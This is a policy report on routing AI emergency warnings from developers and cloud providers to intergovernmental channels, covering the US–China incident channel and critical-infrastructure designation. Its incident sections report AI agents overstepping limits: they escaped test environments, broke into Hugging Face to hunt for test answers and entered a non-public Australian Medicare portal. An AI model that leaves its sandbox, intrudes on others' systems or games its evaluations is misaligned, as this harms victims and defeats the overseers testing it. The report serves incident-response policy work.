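# Connecting frontier AI developers and cloud providers to intergovernmental AI emergency channels

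## The steps from a company's alarm to an international alert

An intergovernmental AI emergency channel lets one government warn another that an AI system is causing, or may soon cause, serious harm across borders. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to build one. The first signs of such an emergency are likely to appear inside private companies, because they train the systems, run the computers and keep the logs. A warning therefore has to pass from a company to a public office, then to other governments, and finally to the companies and institutions that can act on it.

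The companies that matter most are frontier developers and cloud providers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Cloud providers rent out the data centres and computing on which developers train and run those models. Those data centres hold the valuable model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it.

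An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes harm or could have caused it. An incident that does little or no harm but shows how serious harm could occur is a near miss. An AI emergency is an incident serious and fast enough to need an urgent response, and an international channel is for emergencies that cross borders.

### A theft over one weekend

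In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer listed on the stock market in New York runs a model in a cloud provider's data centres in Ireland. At 18:00 UTC on a Friday, the provider sees an abnormal outbound data transfer. At midnight, the developer confirms that someone has copied the model's weights. By noon on Sunday, the stolen model is disrupting a hospital network in a third country.

That leaves 42 hours between the first alarm and the harm, and 36 hours between confirmation and the harm. The timing is also bad, because midnight UTC in winter is 4 p.m. on Friday in California and 7 p.m. in Washington, and in Dublin the weekend has just begun. The government of the hospital's country has seen neither of the two signals that could have warned it.

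### Sharing, notifying and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to distinguish them in a short paper in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The table follows the paper's comparison, with a last row that applies it to the weekend theft.

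| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, with no triggering event | After a defined event, within a set time | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Government awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
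| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, as recipients | The company's own teams and affected parties |
| The weekend theft | The developer describes the intruder's method to its competitors | The developer tells an authority that someone has copied the weights | The provider blocks the transfer and the developer shuts off the intruder's access |

The Forum uses "reporting" mostly to mean a legal duty, though it also allows for voluntary reports. "Incident notification" is a better name for the whole step because it covers any formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred, whether or not a law requires it.

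The distinction matters because a rule made for one purpose can undermine another. The Forum argues that companies will share less with their peers if describing a weakness to them triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. It would also keep most near misses out of mandatory reporting and leave them to voluntary exchange. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so its preference for narrow duties should carry somewhat less weight. But the Forum is right that a deadline that assumes a finished root-cause analysis will either lead to premature, unreliable reports or put an unrealistic burden on the company. The developer knows at midnight on Friday that the weights have been stolen, but it may not know for weeks how the thief got in.

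An international alert only partly fits this scheme. A defined event triggers it, as with a report, but it is as urgent as a response. Governments also send alerts to each other, whereas the Forum's account of reporting treats them as recipients. A reporting rule written for oversight can give a government full information too late for it to warn anyone. The Forum adds that an office able to receive reports may lack the capacity to act on them.

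### Seven steps

The route from alarm to alert and back has seven steps. In the weekend case they look like this.

1. Detect the event. The provider can see how much data is leaving and where it is going. The developer knows what the files are. Neither has the whole picture at 18:00, and six hours pass before they have put it together.
2. Decide whether it is serious enough to tell anyone outside. Somebody at the developer needs the authority to make that call on a Friday afternoon, on incomplete evidence.
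3. Notify an authority. The facts point to several at once: the developer's home government (that of the state where it has its headquarters) in Washington, the state of California, and Irish or European authorities because the data centre is in Ireland. The stock market listing raises the separate matter of what investors must learn, and when.
4. Protect the company and the information. The notice may contain trade secrets, admissions that a litigant could use, and details that would help a second thief. A safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a company from specified consequences of reporting, belongs here. The company's lawyers will ask about it before they let the notice go, so in practice this step has to be settled in advance.
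5. Route the warning to whoever can send it abroad. That may be a national contact point, the office in each state that sends and receives international alerts, or the company may go directly to an international alerting body, an organisation or standing arrangement between governments that checks alerts and passes them on.
6. Alert other governments. Someone must judge that the theft has crossed the threshold for an international warning, ideally before the hospital network supplies the proof.
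7. Send warnings back to companies. The hospital network needs to know what is coming, and other cloud providers need to know what to look for in case the thief is renting their machines. Part of what governments know by then may be classified.

A delay at any step uses up part of the same 36 hours. Different people are responsible for the steps, so even if a company does its own part perfectly, an unstaffed office can still delay the alert over the weekend.

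### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US–China channel is the most prominent attempt so far to build the sixth step. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and by July their governments were reportedly preparing for talks in September, the first on AI under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). On 20 September, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described this as a line of communication, not a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted.

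It accepted within the week. After Xi's visit to the White House, each government announced a "bilateral communication channel", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both wordings. The channel is for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Both texts also establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

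Neither wording is much help to an operator. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. A week after the announcement, Bessent was still speaking of a notification process that he planned to propose and thought Beijing would agree to, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). The leaders had probably agreed to have a channel and left its design for later.

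In a speech on 10 November, Bessent repeated that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel and said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Either government could use the channel to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving "its models", as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) paraphrases it. If the final design keeps that wording, the duty to warn would fall on the country whose model is involved, so the United States would send the alert in the weekend case. The rule works less well for open models, whose weights anyone may download. Brown reports that Bessent said on The Axios Show that powerful Chinese models without guardrails can be imported anywhere in the world. The Chinese developer of such a model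 may know nothing about how someone else uses a copy.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had not announced a date for the November exchange either. Two days later the presidents met in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent's account afterwards was about keeping humans involved in military decisions, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. Trump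 and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Both governments have agreed on the channel, but it is not yet known to be operating.

Four questions remain open: what triggers an alert, who sends and answers it, how fast the other side must reply, and what part companies play. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for alerts, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. There is hardly any information on the role of companies. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. That would be information sharing in the Forum's sense, but it would not tell a developer whom to call in an emergency outside working hours.

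The two countries also have older lines, chiefly a hotline between the capitals and a telephone link between the defence ministries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communications. A military working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). These arrangements connect governments and armed forces, and were not designed for AI.

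A bilateral line also leaves out all other countries. In the weekend case, neither Ireland nor the country with the hospital is on it. Australia was not on it either when an OpenAI model in internal training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026. In comments carried by ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thought that other countries may follow the precedent. Washington is unlikely to lead them into a larger body soon. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

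### The IAPS proposal

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* is the fullest public sketch of how such a line could work. Karson and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote it after the May summit and before the September agreement. They proposed a dedicated channel for urgent notices about AI. They define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, which is close to what "AI emergency" means in this report. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

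They argue against relying on the existing lines partly because the lines are slow. A call on the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice. An American official who asked for one at the provider's first alarm could not speak to Beijing until 18:00 UTC on Sunday, when the hospital network would have been in trouble for at least six hours. The people on those lines lack the technical knowledge to judge what an AI incident means, and the two governments have no common definitions or procedures. The lines also fail when relations are bad. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

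Karson and Koh would therefore put the channel in civilian agencies, keep it narrow, and have both sides use it for routine exchanges so that it works in an emergency. The State Department could lead for the United States, drawing on its experience with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers, could provide technical support. China's foreign ministry could be the counterpart, together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could lead, which would give quicker access to experts. These are suggestions, and the officials who negotiated in September, including Treasury Secretary Bessent, came from other agencies.

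Use of the channel would be voluntary. It would carry factual, technical information and create no enforceable commitments, and neither side could use it to argue over blame, trade intelligence or dispute AI policy. These limits make the plan politically plausible, but they also mean that a government could stay silent about even the most serious incident without breaking a commitment.

Theft of model weights is a hard case for the proposed scope. Karson and Koh include theft by third parties but would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" through other mechanisms. When a theft is discovered, nobody may know who the thief is. American officials have good reason to call Beijing if they suspect a criminal gang, but they will hesitate to reveal what they have noticed if they suspect a Chinese agency. The word "clearly" helps, because on a natural reading an unexplained theft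 can still be reported through the channel. But that presumption would have to be written down beforehand, because officials are unlikely to agree on it during an incident.

The authors concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, and that a government that knows little about what is happening at its own companies could confuse or mislead the other. They would start negotiating the channel anyway, because that takes time and waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. That seems right, provided that the domestic work starts at the same time. A CAISI official with a direct line to Beijing can pass on only what the developer, or the cloud provider in Ireland, has already told the US government.

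## Who detects AI emergencies first

The case for connecting companies to an international alert channel assumes that they notice an emergency first. The AI incidents of 2026 only partly support this assumption.

### What each party can see

No single party sees all of an AI emergency. The table shows what each party can normally observe, though contracts, privacy rules and technical choices change what each can see.

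| Party | Can usually observe | Usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its models on its own service, internal tests and training runs, access to the weights | Copies of its models on other people's machines, damage inside other organisations |
| Cloud provider | Which customer rents which machines, the size and destination of traffic, changes to an account | Often the content of the work, and so whether a heavy load is research or an attack |
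| Outside tester | How models behave in its own tests, sometimes for several competing developers | Anything beyond those tests |
| Victim | Intrusion or damage in its own systems | Which model did it, who was running the model, and who the other victims are |
| Government | Attacks on its own systems, complaints from victims, intelligence about hostile groups | Events inside a company that has not reported them |

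A developer can record a problem without noticing it, because its logs of what its models do in training and testing are far too large for people to read. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its models, using other AI models to read the data.

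Cloud providers appear least in the public record of who detects AI emergencies. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) used an application on the cloud provider Modal as a staging post for an attack. The application belonged to one of Modal's customers, who had left it open to anyone on the internet, and the agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. To Modal, this must have looked much like ordinary traffic from a customer's program. In its account of the response, OpenAI does not credit any cloud provider with raising an alarm. The weekend theft is easier for a provider to detect, because a bulk transfer of weights stands out more than a long series of small commands.

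Governments see the least of what goes on inside a company. Some test models, which gives them an idea of what to expect. OpenAI (2026) cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. But officials can't learn from a test result that a model is attacking a particular server tonight. To find out about actual events, agencies may depend on the news. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, issued an advisory about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. ASD (2026) gave its source as a press report from the day before. By 12 August, OpenAI had made an internal record of a break-in at an Australian government website, which the Australian government knew nothing about.

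### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs the main public repository for AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

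| Date | What the companies knew | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop. | OpenAI names nobody outside |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that someone or something has taken control of a software service in that network, and takes the service offline. | JFrog, the maker of the software, about the flaw |
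| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. | See 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knows that an AI agent system attacked it, but not which model or whose. | The public, and law enforcement by this date |
| 17 July | OpenAI has read about the attack and wants to know whether its own data is affected. | Hugging Face, as a customer |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to another test run. Staff see no connection with Hugging Face. | Nobody yet |
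| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. The two companies compare notes and make the link. | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI knows that its models carried out the attack. | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI has found that the models used accounts on four other services during the attack. | The services' owners, with some notices still to come |

The break-in at Hugging Face was linked to OpenAI nine days after it began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the gap at roughly ten days. For four of those days, the public knew about the attack but not its source. During that time, OpenAI called Hugging Face to ask about OpenAI's own data.

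Neither company could easily have identified the source alone. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. An authority that received reports from both companies might have matched them sooner, but by OpenAI's account, it had nothing that could be matched until 19 July at the earliest.

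OpenAI got its first alert two weeks before the break-in but did not recognise how serious it was. A month before that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing. Hugging Face was therefore the first to understand that there was an emergency, even though OpenAI had the earlier signals. Of the seven steps, detection worked in June, but OpenAI misjudged how serious the signals were.

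The victim, Hugging Face, is an AI company and was unusually well equipped. It caught the intrusion with AI tools that sort through its security data. It then tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to a Chinese open model on its own machines. The intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, which may have delayed the response. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The hospital in the weekend theft would probably handle an intrusion less well than Hugging Face did.

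Hugging Face also could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model. If the attacker had used an open model on rented machines, no developer would have had logs to check, and the source might still be unknown.

### What the authorities heard

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not name the agency or give a date. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish at the end of July whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, which declined to comment. We can say with confidence only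 that American law enforcement probably knew of the intrusion by 16 July, and that it did not know whose model was responsible.

It is harder to say when OpenAI told an authority, or whether it did so before going public. Its account of the response mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research groups and the affected companies, but no public body. OpenAI may still have told one. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for IAPS, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggested that Congress ask whether OpenAI has any rules on when to inform the government, and whether it followed them. They thought the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law.

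A police report is a poor substitute for an alert. It starts an investigation into a suspect, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint once OpenAI had come forward. Investigators may also have good reasons to keep what they learn confidential. An office that sends international alerts would still need that information quickly, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that investigators passed it on.

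### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case moved much more slowly, although OpenAI notified a foreign government directly. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures on health spending. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, operates the site. The breach happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June on Australia's east coast. Some sources give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States, and one early news agency story wrongly put the breach in July. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, so the incident was close to a near miss.

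Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Counting from the American date, nobody noticed the breach for up to 55 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, in a review of old test and training runs that the company undertook after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later. The news took another nine days to get from that agency to the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

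OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to a public address for reporting security flaws. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that someone checks that inbox once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). The agency's security team got to the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours after OpenAI sent it. In the weekend theft, almost exactly the same amount of time passed between the developer's confirmation and the disruption of the hospital network.

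After the weekend, staff began checking on Monday whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. Services Australia told ASD the same day, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

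Some of this delay was ordinary slowness, and some of it arose from where OpenAI sent its message. The message described a "security vulnerability", but it also stated plainly that an OpenAI model had found and used it. Services Australia's team for handling reports of flaws asked whether the flaw existed and how to fix it, as such teams normally do. The people who had to consider what it meant that a foreign company's model had broken into a government server were not on the distribution list.

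Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government about the breach of the Australian health department's website, and called the way it did so unacceptable. He had just spoken by telephone with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) shows that the government knew about the breach before the call, as officials had already held a technical briefing with the company. Albanese used the call to protest, and then made the breach public.

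An earlier conversation might have been more useful. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it. Either way, meeting the chief executive did not get the Australian government a warning, because nobody had made it his job to give one.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the lesson was to inform people even with partial information, and to make sure that several parts of a government hear of it. This complicates the Frontier Model Forum's warning about deadlines that assume a finished analysis, because OpenAI waited for a finished analysis without having set itself such a deadline.

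Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. An official inquiry is looking into why the security agencies missed it. The complaints about the delay are justified, but the Australian government knew of the case only because the company chose to search its old logs and admit what it found.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

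Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. About a week later, Meta said that one of its models got onto the internet during a cyber security test and hacked another company. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The summary in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) does not say when the companies told their victims or whether they notified any government.

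Irregular, a start-up that tests models for developers, ran the tests in both the Meta and Google cases. Its spokesperson said Meta's incident involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. An outside tester that works for several competitors can therefore spot a shared fault that each developer would see only as its own accident. Irregular was in a good position to warn its other clients as soon as one had trouble. It is unclear from the public accounts whether it did so, or whether its contracts would have allowed it.

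Outsiders have also detected incidents without a developer's help. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and said it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Even OpenAI's home government got part of its information about activity on its own websites from a private lab's publication.

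### Where the first warning comes from

A private party was the first to know in all of these cases, so the premise holds with respect to governments, but that party was not always the developer. Hugging Face recognised the most serious attack a week before the developer did, and a newspaper prompted at least one of the other disclosures. Australia, the only foreign government whose experience is documented in detail, learned of the breach 84 days late, from an email to a public inbox. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents of this kind, and if it notified the others the way it notified Services Australia, those notices may have been no more effective.

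These incidents are a skewed sample, however. Nearly all involve agents that strayed during tests, and they are public because a company, a victim or a journalist chose to disclose them. When a thief copies a file, the original stays in place, so nobody outside the developer and its cloud provider can notice the theft until someone uses the copy. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology. Executives told staff that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to the New York Times as relayed by CryptoSlate. The public learned of it more than a year later. The executives may have been right about the intruder, but no government had a chance to check their judgement about national security.

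In the weekend theft, the hospital network would be the next to notice something wrong after those two companies, but it would not know that the model attacking it was stolen or from whom. A channel that takes reports only from developers would not receive the hospital's report. The intake office also needs to accept reports from victims, cloud providers and testers, and to have someone on duty who can tell that a strange data transfer in Ireland and a failing network in another country are part of the same event.

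## Deciding which developers and data centres are covered

An intake office can wait for companies to get in touch, or the state can decide in advance which companies are covered. The usual legal tool for deciding in advance is critical infrastructure designation, in which a government lists certain assets or companies as essential and attaches duties and support to them. Governments created this tool for dams, power grids and hospitals, and they disagree about whether it should cover AI.

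### What a company gets and owes

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates its protection. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, a 2024 presidential order kept the number of critical infrastructure sectors at 16 and assigned each one a federal agency responsible for managing its risk.

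Companies in a critical infrastructure sector can get incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the sector partnerships as voluntary, and much depends on whether private owners are willing to invest in security and report incidents quickly. Binding duties require a separate law, such as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which builds on the list of sectors.

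The American label therefore brings a responsible agency, priority help and threat briefings, while reporting duties and security standards depend on other rules. For an emergency channel, the agency may be the most useful of these, because a developer that discovers a theft would know whom to call and the agency would already know the developer.

### Where AI falls on the American list

As of August 2026, the United States still had 16 critical infrastructure sectors, none of them specific to AI. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, did not add one. It calls for fewer advisory bodies and shifts responsibility to states and industry, but it reserves federal authority for events that no state can manage alone or no company can coordinate. A cross-border AI emergency fits that description well.

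Experts disagree about whether data centres already belong to a critical infrastructure sector. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, described them to a House subcommittee as components of the existing communications and information technology sectors (Montgomery (2026)). American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats AI data centres as having no designation and proposes making them the 17th sector. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called data centres "probably critical" but described AI as derived from infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. On that view, the cloud provider in the weekend theft would probably count as critical infrastructure, but the developer would not.

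TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* reported that the White House gave data storage and data centres less weight in its strategy for critical technologies in August. This adds to the confusion, but the strategy uses a different list, and the change does not affect the infrastructure sectors.

CISA may be able to include developers without creating a new sector. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework for its confidential talks with infrastructure companies. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026. CISA appoints the members of ANCHOR-CI's councils, and key meetings are exempt from transparency laws (CyberScoop). ExecutiveGov reports that some councils are for industries that fit no single sector. AFCEA, a defence communications association, reports that councils can include companies in emerging industries. Matt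 Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors.

Adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the information technology sector would be the quickest option. It would give them a seat and a contact, but not necessarily a duty to report. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models doesn't impose such a duty, because participation in its framework is voluntary (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026).

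### Britain, the European Union and Australia

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation promised operators priority support in a crisis but put no new statutory duties on them. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would impose such duties by making data centres an essential service. It would cover centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. The existing network and information systems regulations have covered cloud services since 2018.

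The Commons finished with the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the Lords, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). It was still not law on 10 September, when the law firm Gowling WLG last updated its guide, *Regulating data centres*, so British data centres did not yet have these duties two years after their designation. Even after the bill passes, the duties will need secondary legislation and codes of practice, according to the guide.

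The bill is mainly a response to outages, but a thief could copy model weights without causing one. To justify the bill, the UK government cites a failure that disrupted patient care and cost a hospital trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending.

EU law covers more of the weekend theft. The NIS2 directive of 2022 lists cloud computing and data centre services as digital infrastructure, and automatically applies to most medium-sized and large providers. Its definition of an incident includes loss of confidentiality, so a copied file can count even if every machine keeps running. NIS2 has no category for AI developers, though a developer that sells access to its models online might qualify as a cloud provider.

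Under NIS2, a cloud provider is supervised by the member state where it has its main EU establishment, which is normally where it makes its cyber security decisions. If the provider in the weekend theft makes them in Luxembourg, its supervisor is there, not in Dublin. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and Ireland missed the October 2024 deadline for passing one.

A second EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), deals with technology suppliers to banks and other financial firms. EU supervisors designate suppliers as critical according to how much the financial system depends on them and how hard they would be to replace. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA lets supervisors monitor these suppliers closely, but it is the financial firms that must report incidents,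 and they would have nothing to report if the stolen model harmed none of them.

In Australia, whether a data centre counts as critical depends on its customers. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which parliament extended to data storage and processing in 2021, covers commercial facilities that mainly serve governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure. In a serious cyber attack, the government can direct a company's response and, as a last resort, have the Australian Signals Directorate intervene. These powers are stronger than any in the American sector system. But a data centre that only trains models for its own developer may fall outside the definition, even if the models are dangerous. The sector rules probably did not require OpenAI to warn the Australian government about the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was not storing Australian data.

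### Proposals to designate developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) makes the fullest case for designating developers. The advocacy group wants the president to create an AI sector that includes model developers and their weights, data centres, chip makers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Designation would bring the sector under CIRCIA and give it a responsible agency, security standards and intelligence assessments. The agency could also identify "systemically important entities" for priority attention. The group told CyberScoop that CISA should lead the sector, as it already does for eight others.

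The proposal applies four tests that CISA developed for new sectors: the assets must serve a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave risks unmanaged, and coordination must help. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks that AI passes all four, unlike space and the bioeconomy, which the 2024 order left out. Officials said at the time that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. The same objection could apply to AI, and the group's own evidence of how extensively government, finance and energy use AI supports it. The group's better argument is that no existing agency has authority over threats such as weight theft and the poisoning of training data.

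Two proposals in Congress would regulate developers without waiting for a sector to be designated. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, includes unauthorised access and exfiltration in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which should cover the weekend theft. Senator Warner's bills would put frontier models and the data centres supporting them under mandatory federal oversight, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

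### Facilities, services, companies or models

These regimes and proposals attach duties to different things. The table applies each choice to the weekend theft.

| What the state designates | Example | Whom or what it covers in the weekend theft | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | The UK bill, the American Security Project proposal | The data centre in Ireland | The developer, and possibly any theft that leaves the building and its power supply intact |
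| Services | NIS2 | The cloud provider, which sees the transfer at 18:00 on Friday | The developer, which knows what the files are |
| Companies | The Frontier Act | The developer, which confirms the theft at midnight | The cloud provider, the outside tester and the hospital network |
| Models | The EU's AI Act | The stolen model, through duties on its developer | Weaker models that can still do serious harm, and anyone who runs a stolen copy |

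A facility rule would also miss some incidents, because some data centre operators supply only the building, power and cooling, while their tenants run the machines. Such an operator would notice a fire but not an outbound transfer of model weights.

Rules for services and rules for companies each provide only half the information someone would need in an emergency on Friday evening. A rule that covered only developers would also have left out Hugging Face, which was the first to recognise the July attack as an emergency.

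The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it lets the European Commission designate other models. This threshold is easy to check, but it needs regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing.

An emergency channel should probably start with a short list of companies that train the most capable models, plus every cloud provider that stores or runs those models' weights. The United States could reach the Irish data centre by requiring the Californian developer to use only hosts that have agreed to report. Victims and testers don't need to be designated, as long as the intake office accepts their reports.

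The list should stay short. When the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate important assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later, stricter list had 1,404 entries in May 2021, and even then CISA and others told auditors that the results were of little use. An AI sector that includes every chip supplier could have the same problem. Chip manufacturers matter for the supply of AI, but they are unlikely to see the first signs of a stolen or misbehaving model. Britain's 1-megawatt threshold for data centres may suit a law about outages, but it would fill an emergency contact list with operators that will never host a frontier model.

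### Objections to designation

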